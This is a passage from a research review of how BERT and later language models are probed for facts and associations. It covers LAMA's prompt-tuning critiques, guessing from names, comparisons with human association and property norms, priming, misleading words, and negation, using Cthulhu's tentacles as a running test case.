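| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues, best single | 47.0 | 25.6 |
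| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the handwritten prompts on the easy facts, but only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, so better prompts probably recovered some facts that BERT had learned. This is uncertain, because the hard set may contain patterns that the classifiers missed. Tuning the prompts could also make answers worse. For example, both methods placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

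The lower-bound argument therefore doesn't work for a prompt that has been fitted to known answers. It can also fail for handwritten prompts, because it assumes that a right answer reflects a stored fact rather than a good guess.

### Educated guesses

Cao and colleagues tested how much of BERT's performance was guessing. They found that its predictions with and without the subject's name are often strongly correlated. They also built a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as T-REx, but with every answer to a relation appearing equally often. The five most frequent answers to a relation account for an average of 48.0% of its facts in LAMA and 7.8% in WIKI-UNI.

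If BERT were retrieving facts, its answers should have spread out in the same way, but they hardly did. Its five most frequent predictions covered 57.9% of the questions in LAMA and 52.2% in WIKI-UNI. With the handwritten prompts, the larger BERT's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

They found that prompts tended to score better when BERT's usual answers to them matched the answers in LAMA. For the question of where someone worked, "[S] was born in [O]" scored 40.3%, while "[S] used to work in [O]" scored only 11.0%. The first is plainly a worse way to ask, but it does better because the places BERT tends to predict after "born in" happen to resemble LAMA's list of workplaces.

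A second experiment put ten worked examples before each question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a question about Steve Jobs. Precision rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. Cao and colleagues then compared the right answer's rank among words of its own type, such as cities, with and without the examples. The rank improved in 33.1% of cases, worsened in 31.5% and stayed the same in the rest. The examples had helped BERT predict the right type of word but had not generally helped it choose the right word within that type.

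Adding a paragraph about the subject, retrieved from Wikipedia, raised precision to 41.4%, but the gain depended on whether the paragraph contained the answer. Precision rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when it did and fell slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%, when it didn't. Masking the answer in the paragraph removed only part of the benefit, because BERT could often work out the masked word from the text around it. Precision still rose from 39.6% to 60.8% where it could, compared with a rise from 28.8% to 35.8% where it couldn't.

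Cao and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores mainly measured how well the prompts fitted the dataset. Their own results suggest that this is slightly overstated. In WIKI-UNI, the most frequent answer to a relation accounts for only 1.7% of its facts on average, so a model that ignored the subject and always gave the same answer could score no higher than that. BERT scored almost ten times as much. Some of the fall from 30.4% may also have happened because evening out the answers gives rare ones more weight, and BERT is worse at predicting words it has seldom read. The subject clearly affected BERT's answers, but this could be because BERT had learned something about the person or because the name itself was a clue.

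### Guessing from the name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) shows that a person's name can help BERT guess facts about them. Asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the smaller BERT correctly predicted French. But it predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also predicted English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis, both French speakers.

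Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers BERT could guess from the name. First they deleted those whose answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch" and Apple. This removed 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then they had BERT complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____". If the right answer was among its top three for either the first name or the surname, they deleted the original question. On the combined Google-RE and T-REx questions, the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%, and the larger one's from 30.6% to 23.0%.

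A second result makes it unlikely that the remaining questions were simply harder. Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector for that specific person or thing, derived from Wikipedia's text and links. The smaller BERT then scored 29.1% on the full set and 28.2% on the filtered one, so the filtered questions were difficult mainly for a model that had to rely on names. BERT's original 20.2% on the filtered set is better evidence that it had learned some facts, although names can contain clues that the filters missed.

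### What this means for Cthulhu

The criticisms that followed LAMA all come from tests on facts about people, places, organizations and products. None of these papers repeated LAMA's ConceptNet experiment, so it is unclear how far the criticisms apply to everyday associations.

The objection about prompts applies fully to the Cthulhu test, so the test needs a baseline. BERT might also predict a body part for the gap without linking any particular one to Cthulhu, just as worked examples helped it predict a city but not the right one. Comparing "tentacles" with "fangs" tests for this.

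If someone tuned prompts on a list of monsters and their body parts, and most of the monsters had claws, the tuning program might find a string of words that produced "claws" for everything. The ConceptNet sentences in LAMA avoid this problem because people wrote them for another purpose and nobody adjusted them to BERT. Any longer prompt also risks leaking the answer. A passage that describes an octopus-like head will make "tentacles" likely for any monster, so the prediction would reflect the passage rather than what BERT encodes about Cthulhu.

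Guessing from names is a concern for Cthulhu but much less so for birds, since nothing in the spelling of "bird" suggests feathers. It is also a different kind of mistake when we are testing for associations rather than facts. BERT does associate "Jean" with French, and the error is treating this as a fact about one actor. If BERT linked tentacles with odd names full of consonants, that would also be an association, but not the one people mean when they talk about Cthulhu.

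Allowing only one correct answer is a bigger problem for associations than for facts. A person has one birthplace, but a monster can have tentacles, claws and wings, and a test that accepts only the first-ranked word will miss most of them. Later researchers reused LAMA's material, adding "not" or misleading words to its sentences, or looking for neurons in BERT that affect particular facts.

### How researchers measure knowledge now

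Recent studies separate what a model has stored from what it can produce when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the answer appears, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. More than half of its gradable responses must be correct on at least one of these tasks. They count a fact as known if the model passes four questions without the article, two differently worded ones in each direction. The lower-bound argument still applies to the first definition, where one successful prompt is enough, while the second requires every prompt to succeed.

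GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts directly, without first generating intermediate reasoning. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited articles and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Most models also found questions that reversed the original order harder, except in multiple-choice form. A model might therefore complete an article's description of Cthulhu's head but fail to name Cthulhu when asked which monster has a head like that.

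Cao and colleagues' experiment with added paragraphs is a reason for some caution here, because an article can help a model guess a missing word it never learned. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the text. The smallest model they tested, with a billion weights, failed to encode 85% of the facts, so a weak model evidently couldn't guess most answers from the articles. A stronger model may still be better at guessing.

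Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, use a much smaller hint. When a model gets a question wrong, they supply the first token of the right answer and let it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens. A random first token made accuracy worse. Because the right token is a clue, they also compared it with wrong first tokens that began the same type of answer and had been about equally likely beforehand. The models continued the right tokens more confidently, even when they would not have produced those tokens on their own.

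*Explaining Black-box Language Models with Knowledge Probing Systems* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the roles that a situation implies, such as the traveller in a journey, rather than named people and places. The questions are multiple-choice, with wrong options such as "reader" and "hearer". BERT without further training got 32.9% right on the combined test set, slightly below the 34.4% for random choice. This is a poor result for such ordinary associations, but the format may account for much of the failure, because BERT was trained to fill gaps in running text rather than choose between lettered options.

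## Comparing BERT with human word associations

LAMA compares BERT's answers with databases and sentences that people wrote for other purposes. Psychologists have collected lists of what people associate with a word, which are better suited to testing the claim about Cthulhu. Predictions that resemble these lists would be evidence that BERT links concepts roughly as people do.

### Free association and property lists

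In a free association test, the experimenter gives people a cue word and asks for the first word that comes to mind. Rodriguez and Merlo (2020), in *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, use a collection published in 2004, in which more than 6,000 people gave about 750,000 responses to 5,019 cues. The strength of an association is the share of people who gave a particular response:

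strength(cue → response) = people who gave the response / people who received the cue

If 20 out of 100 people answered "octopus" to "squid", the association strength would be 0.2. The response can have any relation to the cue, so people might answer "octopus", "ink" or "dinner" to "squid".

Property listing is more specific. The experimenter names a concept and asks what it is, what it has, what it is made of and what it does. The best-known norms are from 2005. In them, 725 people listed properties for 541 concepts, such as that a dolphin is intelligent and lives in oceans. A larger collection, the CSLB norms, has 638 concepts with about 34 properties each, and records how many people gave each property. "Cthulhu has tentacles" is a statement of this kind, and a tester could ask Lovecraft's readers to list Cthulhu's properties the same way.

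People's lists have gaps too. Nobody writes that a dog is larger than a pencil, although everyone would agree. People list properties that set a concept apart, such as mooing, more often than those it shares with many others, such as having a heart.

### Guessing the concept from its properties

In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) made fill-in-the-blank sentences from the CSLB norms to test BERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on more text. They hid the concept and added its properties one at a time, starting with those people had listed most often. For "A ____ has fur", RoBERTa's top words were "dog", "cat" and "fox". After they added that the thing was big and had claws, "bear" came second, behind "cat". "Bear" came first in a sentence with eight properties, including being brown and living in woods.

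They did this for 266 concepts with up to ten properties each, which made 2,660 sentences. They left out concepts that begin with a vowel sound, such as "octopus", because the word "a" before the gap makes them unlikely answers.

The main measure was mean reciprocal rank. A model scores 1 for a sentence if it ranks the right concept first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. These scores are then averaged. With one property, the larger RoBERTa scored 0.23, slightly below the 0.25 it would get by ranking the right concept fourth every time. Scores rose steeply over the first four or five properties and more slowly after that. With all ten, the smaller and larger versions of the two models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85. The larger RoBERTa did better with four properties than any of the others with ten. The larger BERT performed about as well as the smaller RoBERTa.

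A model that always ranked the right concept second would score 0.5, so Weir and colleagues are wrong to take a score above 0.5 to mean that the right concept came first in most cases. A score of 0.85 is much stronger evidence of this, because a model must rank the right concept first at least 70% of the time to reach it.

The properties that people listed most often also helped the models more than randomly chosen ones did. Visual properties, such as having fur, helped less than facts about where an animal lives or what it does. One reason may be that visual properties are less distinctive. The average visual property in the norms belongs to about six concepts, compared with about three for the average non-visual property. Tentacles are visible, but few animals have them, so they should be a better clue than fur.

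### Listing the properties of a concept

Weir and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, which is closer to "Cthulhu has many ____". They gave the models sentences such as "Everyone knows that a bear has ____" and compared the predictions with the single-word properties people had listed.

Several answers can be right here, so they used mean average precision. Suppose people listed "fur" and "claws", and a model ranked "teeth" first, "fur" second, "legs" third and "claws" fourth. One of the first two words is right, and two of the first four are, so the precision is 0.5 at both correct answers and the average is 0.5. A model that put "fur" and "claws" in the first two places would score 1. The results over the whole vocabulary were:

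| Words before the gap | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, smaller | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.190 |
| is a | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.266 | 0.462 |
| has | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.317 |
| has a | 0.202 | 0.260 | 0.136 | 0.263 |
| made of | 0.307 | 0.328 | 0.335 | 0.503 |

The "has" row is the most relevant to tentacles, and the larger BERT did very badly on it, scoring 0.043. Part of the reason is grammatical, because "has" can also introduce a verb, as in "has arrived". When Weir and colleagues considered only words that people had given as properties of some concept, its score rose to 0.138, which is still low. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Removing "Everyone knows that" lowered the larger RoBERTa's score for "has" by 0.279, to about 0.04, but raised the smaller BERT's score for "is a" by 0.113.

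Some of the better scores may depend little on which concept is in the sentence. Both versions of BERT predicted that nearly everything was made of wood, which is right for many household objects. The smaller RoBERTa often answered "has legs" whatever the concept was. Weir and colleagues did not test the models on the same sentences with the concept hidden, so it is unclear how much of the 0.328 for "made of" reflects a link between particular objects and their materials. The table doesn't show that RoBERTa is "profoundly effective" at listing properties, though they describe it that way for both directions in their abstract.

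Apidianaki and Garí Soler, in *All Dolphins Are Intelligent and Some Are Friendly*, tested only this direction and only adjectives. They took 509 nouns from the 2005 norms, with about three adjectives each, and tried eleven phrasings, such as "a balloon is ____" and "most balloons are ____". BERT succeeded on a noun if its top predictions included any of the adjectives listed for that noun.

BERT's first choice was rarely on the list. When allowed ten predictions, the larger BERT succeeded for 287 of the 509 nouns (56.4%) with its best phrasing, "most balloons are ____", and the smaller one succeeded for 222 with its own best phrasing. Plural sentences generally worked better than singular ones, probably because they are more natural. For two of the singular phrasings, BERT did worse than a baseline that listed the words most often before the noun in a large collection of text. Apidianaki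 and Garí Soler conclude that BERT has only "marginal knowledge" of these properties.

As in LAMA, the list of accepted answers leaves out some good ones. For mittens, people had listed "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT's predictions included "white", "red", "thick" and "thin". Counting synonyms as correct raised the scores, but it isn't easy to say which answers are right. When two linguistics graduates judged BERT's predictions for 90 nouns, they agreed only moderately on which words described a property of the noun and which described a passing state. For instance, "inflated" seems a reasonable description of a balloon, but not all balloons are inflated.

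BERT's result in a second experiment is harder to excuse. Three people had judged whether properties applied to all, most, some, few or none of the things they described. Apidianaki and Garí Soler hid the first word of sentences such as "____ bananas are healthy" and checked whether BERT ranked "all" or "most" higher for properties that nearly all the things have, and "some" higher for the rest. It tended to rank "all" higher in both cases. The ranking of the three words mostly followed how common they are in English, which suggests that the property had little influence. This would be like giving "tentacles" a high probability for Cthulhu without distinguishing "Cthulhu has tentacles" from "Cthulhu sometimes has tentacles".

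BERT's internal vectors did contain some of the missing information. A simple classifier that used them distinguished typical properties from others with 65.8% accuracy, on a set where half the examples were typical. Training BERT further raised the accuracy to 69.7%. The adjectives in the test had not appeared in the training examples, so the classifier could not have succeeded just by learning that "small" is usually a typical property.

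### What people and texts leave unsaid

These two papers seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. BERT did well when it had to find one noun from up to ten properties, but badly when it had to find a few particular adjectives from one noun. In the "is" row of the table above, which is the closest match to the adjective test, both versions of BERT scored only 0.08. A person would probably also find it easier to guess "bear" from ten clues than to guess which three adjectives strangers had written down for it.

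Training text also overrepresents unusual properties and underrepresents ordinary ones, which researchers call reporting bias. Writers rarely mention that bananas are yellow, because readers already know it, but they do mention when a banana is green. A model that learns only from text could therefore associate a thing only weakly with its most obvious property. It can still learn what kind of thing a banana is, because writers state this in texts such as encyclopedia articles.

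In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected the colours that people perceive in 521 common objects and compared them with the colours mentioned in text and the colours language models predicted. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with what people perceive. This was less true of models that also learned from images. So the models had learned the associations in their text quite well, including its distortions.

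Property listing avoids some of this bias by asking people for things they would not normally bother to say. This makes it a demanding comparison for BERT. Apidianaki and Garí Soler suggest that people might give different properties if they filled in the same blanks as the model, which would be a fairer test.

Reporting bias may be less of a problem for Cthulhu than for bananas. Nobody has seen Cthulhu, so anyone who introduces it has to describe it, and its tentacles are its most striking feature. Writers can mention a squid without mentioning its tentacles. BERT may associate tentacles more strongly with Cthulhu than with some real animals that have them, although Cthulhu's name is much rarer in its training text than theirs.

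### Nearest words and one-way links

Rodriguez and Merlo asked whether BERT's vectors share the general traits of human associations. They first used the vectors that the smaller BERT stores for whole words, before any processing in context. For each cue, they ranked the other words by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The word that people gave most often had a median rank of 4 and was the nearest word in 13.0% of cases. When they combined different forms of a word, the median rank was 3 and the share was 24.2%. An older model based on topics had a median rank of 50.5 on the same norms.

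The agreement was much weaker for less common responses. The fifth most common response had a median rank of 230 when word forms were kept separate. For "abdomen", people's top answers were "stomach", "belly", "organ", "body" and "muscle". BERT's vectors put "stomach" first and "belly" fourth, but "muscle" 8,368th. For "necessary", they put "money" 11,869th. These vectors seem better at finding words with similar meanings than words for things that go together. Cthulhu and tentacles go together but don't mean the same thing, so a low cosine similarity between their vectors would be weak evidence that BERT doesn't associate them.

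Human associations are also stronger in one direction than the other. People would rather say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. The usual explanation is that people know more about China, so the features it shares with North Korea are a smaller part of what they know about it. Rodriguez and Merlo put 21 pairs of countries into sentences in both orders and compared the two countries' vectors. With "is similar to", the vectors were closer in the order people prefer for 16 of the 21 pairs. With "is essentially", they were closer in that order for only 12, little better than chance.

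In their larger tests, BERT mostly differed from people. People responded with a word more common than the cue in 63% of associations, but only 30% of BERT's nearest words were more common than the cue. With pairs such as "dog" and "animal", the vectors were closer when the general word came first, as in "an animal is similar to a dog", which is the less natural order. But the difference was tiny (0.452 against 0.443 in cosine similarity), and the researchers relied on their own intuition about what people would prefer.

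A third trait is that associations do not carry over along a chain. "Asteroid" suggests "belt" and "belt" suggests "buckle", but "asteroid" does not suggest "buckle". Similarly, Cthulhu could suggest squid and squid could suggest calamari without Cthulhu suggesting calamari. Rodriguez and Merlo found that BERT agreed well with people about such broken chains when they required a high similarity before counting two words as associated. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because all but 263 of their 12,664 chains were broken in the human data, and a stricter requirement makes the third pair more likely to fail.

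Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, got a better result on direction by using BERT's predictions instead of the distance between vectors. They took Wikipedia paragraphs containing both words of a pair, hid each word in turn, and used BERT's probabilities to calculate

log P(b | a) − log P(a | b)

This quantity is positive if a brings out b more readily than b brings out a. The researchers also calculated it from three collections of human associations. On the largest, with about 30,000 pairs, the average correlation with people was 0.42 for the smaller BERT and 0.49 for the larger. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.41. The human collections correlated with one another at only about 0.6 to 0.7 for the most common type of pair, so the larger BERT was not very far behind.

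Some of this agreement may come from word frequency. To estimate P(b | a), Zhang and colleagues added up BERT's probabilities for b and divided the total by the number of times a appeared in Wikipedia, so the relative frequency of the two words directly affects the result. People also favour common words. Frequency can't easily explain why the larger BERT did better than the smaller one, since the counts were the same for both. But all the models had trouble with the direction of association in pairs where one thing has the other, as Cthulhu has tentacles.

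### Categories and typical members

People also sort things into categories and find some members more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with three classic studies of these judgments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. It grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors and measured how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where chance scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

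The larger BERT scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. In BERT, the similarity between words like "robin" and "bird" had a correlation of 0.38 with people's typicality ratings, compared with less than 0.15 in most next-word predictors. BERT's vectors thus reflect which things belong together much better than which are the best examples of a category. Apidianaki and Garí Soler's test with "all" and "some" had a similar result for properties.

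The paper's first version used only input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before any attention takes place. The results could therefore provide little evidence of how the models process a word, and comparing them with the models' total size made little sense. The defence was that people in the original studies also judged words without a surrounding sentence. A revised version adds vectors from all the hidden layers, using simple prompts, and the match with human categories improves. But the weakness at typicality remained, as the layers that best separated categories were usually worse at it than the input embeddings.

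Shani and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they suggest that understanding and generating language may need different kinds of model. The models they compared differ in training text, age and size as well as purpose, and older methods that assign each word a fixed vector did about as well as many large models. BERT's results support a more modest conclusion, that a network doesn't have to be enormous to form good human-like categories. But we can't tell from those categories what BERT associates with their members, because a model could place squid firmly among sea creatures without linking it to tentacles.

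### What text can teach about tentacles

The meaning of "tentacle" includes how tentacles look and how animals use them to touch and grab. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models capture such aspects of a word's meaning. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on the same scales that people had used. Some scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, or through actions with body parts such as the hands or mouth.

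For each scale, Xu and colleagues compared how closely a model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the scales for the senses, and 2 of 20 on those for bodily actions. The six sensory and bodily cases all came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, and none came from the two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was also largest on scales connected with vision, although the two models differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

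This is a weaker objection to the Cthulhu claim than it might appear, because the claim is only about association. Text can teach a model that the word "tentacles" goes with "Cthulhu" even if it doesn't teach what a tentacle looks like or how it grips. Whether knowing what a tentacle is requires contact with the world is a separate question. However, the results suggest that a text-only model may be less reliable about details that writers seldom describe, such as whether Cthulhu's tentacles would feel rough or smooth.

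In *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) report a worse result for BERT itself. It scored close to 50%, the level of random guessing, on the colour, shape, material, weight, temperature and hardness of objects. But they had BERT fill in "yes" or "no" after a question, while they tested OPT, a family of next-word predictors, by comparing the probabilities of whole statements. The smallest OPT model, which is about the size of the smaller BERT, got 82% right on materials. The different question format probably explains a good part of that gap. Even so, the largest OPT model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance at judging which of two objects was heavier, so the models did have difficulty with some physical properties.

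Models much stronger than BERT still differ from people when asked to come up with associations themselves. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list properties or situations for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four types, such as sensory experiences and verbal associations, and compared how often models and people gave each type for each word. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and inner states.

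When Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales instead, the best correlation was 0.76, not far below the human level of 0.89. The models could judge connections they would not have listed. This difference between listing and rating matters for Cthulhu too, even though most of the nouns in the listing test are nothing like sea monsters. A model might leave tentacles out of a free list of Cthulhu's properties and still rate them as strongly connected with it, so it is worth using both tests.

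## Misleading BERT with stray words and the word "not"

People who believe that birds can fly will complete "Birds can ____" with "fly" even if someone has just said "talk", and they won't complete "Birds cannot ____" with "fly". If an association in BERT works like a belief, adding "not" should change BERT's prediction and adding a stray word shouldn't. If the association only links words, the stray word may change the prediction and "not" may have little effect.

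### Priming with a related word

People read "pilot" aloud faster, and decide faster that it is a real word, after "airplane" than after "table". Psychologists call this priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, looked for something similar in BERT, using 2,112 sets of words from priming experiments on people. They put a related or an unrelated word before a sentence with a gap and compared the probabilities of the target word:

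F = log₂ [ P(pilot | airplane. I want to become a ____) / P(pilot | table. I want to become a ____) ]

They call F the facilitation and measure it in bits. One bit means that "airplane" makes "pilot" twice as probable as "table" does.

For each target, the researchers found sentences that restricted what could fill the gap to different degrees, measured by the probability BERT gave to its most likely word. "He lost the ____ yesterday" allows almost any object, so putting "lock" in front could make "key" much more likely. "She opened the door using a ____" already suggests a key, so "lock" adds little. Facilitation was greatest in the sentence "the last word of this sentence is ____", which gives no clue to the word, and it fell as the sentences became more informative. Experiments on people have found a similar pattern.

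The type of relation mattered too. Effects in the sentence without clues were much larger for synonyms, opposites and members of the same category, such as "bed" and "sofa", than for other pairs. Cthulhu and tentacles are more like "leaf" and "tree", which belong to one of the groups with smaller effects.

In informative sentences, putting a related word in front often made BERT less likely to predict the expected word. With "champagne" in front of a sentence about a young artist who spent many hours a day ____, the larger BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79. With "drawing" in front, "painting" fell to 0.10 and "drawing" itself rose to 0.88. The facilitation is log₂(0.10/0.79), or about −3 bits. BERT repeated the earlier word here, but repetition can't explain every case. In "she cooked up some eggs, ____, and toast", "bacon" had a probability of 0.78 with "meteorite" in front, but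 with "pork" in front it dropped out of the top five, behind "potatoes" and "pancakes".

F can be positive simply because the unrelated word lowered the target's probability. Misra and colleagues therefore also counted how often the related word made the target more probable than it was in the sentence alone. In the most informative sentences, this happened less than half the time. Putting "Cthulhu" in front of a sentence that already made "tentacles" likely might therefore make "tentacles" less probable, even if BERT strongly associated the two words.

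### Stray words before a question

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used stray words to lead BERT away from the right answer. They took sentences from LAMA that the larger BERT had completed correctly and put a wrong answer and a question mark in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ____". They call the inserted word a misprime. Here, the misprime lowered the probability of "fly" from about 0.61 to 0.08 and raised that of "talk" to 0.82.

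They tried several kinds of misprime. For "Munich is located in ____", a random word might be "Dinosaurs", a right answer to a similar question "Somalia", and a wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly "Prussia". Since BERT had completed every sentence correctly beforehand, accuracy started at 100%. It fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Text in front of the sentence | Everyday associations (ConceptNet) | Facts where many subjects share an answer (T-REx) |
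|---|---|---|
| Random word | 52.1 | 22.1 |
| Right answer to a similar question | 59.6 | 48.3 |
| Wrong answer that BERT ranked highly | 82.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | 70.6 | 41.2 |

Twenty remarks such as "Good to know" between the misprime and the question removed only part of the effect. But a random word lowered BERT's score on everyday associations by 52 points (first row), which complicates Kassner and Schütze's conclusion that a misprime doesn't confuse BERT merely by being there. Much of the drop there must come from starting the text with an odd fragment, and only the remaining 31 points from the choice of a tempting word. Misra and colleagues avoided this problem by always putting some word in front. The ConceptNet figures also come from only 146 sentences.

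The layout of the text also matters. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) added a passage to each of LAMA's factual questions. The passage was about a different subject and contained a plausible wrong answer. The larger BERT's accuracy fell by 12.4 points when they ran the question and passage together, but by only 0.5 when they marked them as two separate segments, as in BERT's training. They suggest that BERT discounts irrelevant passages partly because it was trained to classify whether one passage follows another. In line with this, RoBERTa, which did not have that training, was more easily misled even when they separated the two. So BERT can disregard misleading text in some layouts, though they tested whole passages, not single words, and left out the everyday associations.

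Priming in people is a partial defence of BERT. A related word changes how quickly people respond, so something can be influenced to some extent by word associations and still have beliefs. But it would be strange for a person to answer that birds can talk because someone had just said "talk". Kassner and Schütze assume, without reporting a test, that people would ignore their misprimes.

### Adding "not"

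Kassner and Schütze also inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's sentences. The larger BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 after "Birds can" and 0.74 after "Birds cannot", so the negation raised the probability of "fly" even though it made the sentence false. The model also completed "A beagle is not a type of ____" with "dog".

They measured how often BERT's top word stayed the same when a sentence was negated. For the larger BERT, this was 31.3% of the time on everyday associations, 41.9% on the questions from SQuAD, and between 22.7% and 54.2% on the three groups of T-REx facts. They also measured the correlation between BERT's rankings of the vocabulary for the plain and negated sentences, which was 88.6% on everyday associations. A high correlation is partly expected, because both sentences need the same part of speech. But when they compared sentences about different subjects,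 such as Einstein's birthplace and Newton's, the correlations were lower in most groups, so changing the name usually affected BERT's predictions more than adding "not".

Their abstract says that models "do not distinguish" the two kinds of sentence. This goes too far, because BERT's top word changed in more than two thirds of the everyday examples. Some of the changes were sensible. After "The capital of X is not", BERT's top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which are more likely continuations than the name of another city. But a different answer may be just as false as the first, so the overlap alone can't show how often BERT handled "not" correctly.

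Ettinger tested this more directly by comparing the probabilities BERT gave to a true and a false ending for sentences like "A robin is a ____" and "A robin is not a ____", with "bird" and "tree" as the choices. Both sizes of BERT preferred the true ending for all 18 plain sentences and for none of the 18 negated ones, though guessing would get about half of those right. One would expect this if BERT ranked the endings by how closely they were related to the subject, such as "robin", and ignored "not".

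The sentences come from a 1983 experiment on people, whose results were surprisingly similar to BERT's. The experimenters measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which indicates how unexpected the word is. "Bird" was the more expected ending by this measure even after "A robin is not a", although people with time to think know that the resulting sentence is false. Ettinger chose her tests because the N400 differs from people's considered answers on them, and on this one BERT's predictions resemble the N400.

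Ettinger also tried more natural sentences from a later study, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ____", with "easy" and "difficult" as the possible endings. When these sentences were negated, the smaller BERT preferred the true ending 87.5% of the time and the larger one 100%. On less natural negated sentences, such as one saying that vitamins and proteins are not very "good" or "bad", both scored 0%. Each percentage is based on only eight sentences. She suspects that BERT did better on the natural sentences because similar statements are common in its training text. If so, it may have learned what usually follows "quitting isn't very" without learning what "not" means.

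### Why "not" changes so little

Kassner and Schütze suggest that negated sentences are too rare in the training text, so BERT bases its prediction on the most similar sentences it was trained on. These are usually positive, and BERT fills in a word that makes the negated sentence false. But *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, so negation words themselves must have been common in BERT's training text.

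The harder problem is probably that "not" is a poor clue to which word comes next. Writers deny things that a reader might believe, such as that a whale is a fish, and have no reason to mention that a robin is not a tree. The word after "is not a" is therefore often closely related to the subject, just as it is after "is a". A model can lower its loss a good deal by learning which words go together, and gain little more by learning how "not" affects them. Ettinger similarly explains that training rewards whatever predicts words reliably, which negation often doesn't. Negation may be a poor clue in other training material too. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) found that one can often ignore the negations in these corpora and still get the right answers.

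Kassner and Schütze's own experiment suggests that rarity is not the whole explanation. They trained a BERT model from random weights on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, in which 200 invented subjects had properties from ten pairs of opposites. If a subject "is good", it also "is not bad". For some subjects the training text had only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and the model had to work out the others. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training but did no better than chance on the new ones. When they then trained it to classify sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right. The network could therefore learn the distinction, but it had not done so by filling in blanks. However, an artificial language with 349 tokens is very different from English, where other sentences can help.

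### Negated sentences with a natural answer

"Birds cannot ____" has a vast number of true completions, including "drive" and "divide", and none is the obvious choice. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that such sentences test how well a model can guess the situation more than how well it can handle negation. Someone looking at an ostrich, for example, could reasonably say that these birds cannot fly. This is a good objection to looking only at the top word, since the probability of a right answer may be spread over hundreds of words. The objection is weaker against Ettinger's comparison of "bird" and "tree", although "A robin is not a tree" is still an odd thing to say.

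Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore added a sentence of context before the blank. For example, the first sentence introduces Jessica, who doesn't like to sail, and the next begins "However, she does like to ____". Their best model, a large RoBERTa they had trained further, repeated the first sentence's verb only 8% of the time after a negation, compared with about 52% after a positive sentence. Most of the other models, including both sizes of BERT, also repeated it less after a negation.

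But their positive and negative examples differed in more than the negation. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, removed the other differences. They started from pairs such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____", and kept only those where the model repeated the verb. Then they changed one or both sentences and measured how far the repetition rate fell from 100%, in percentage points:

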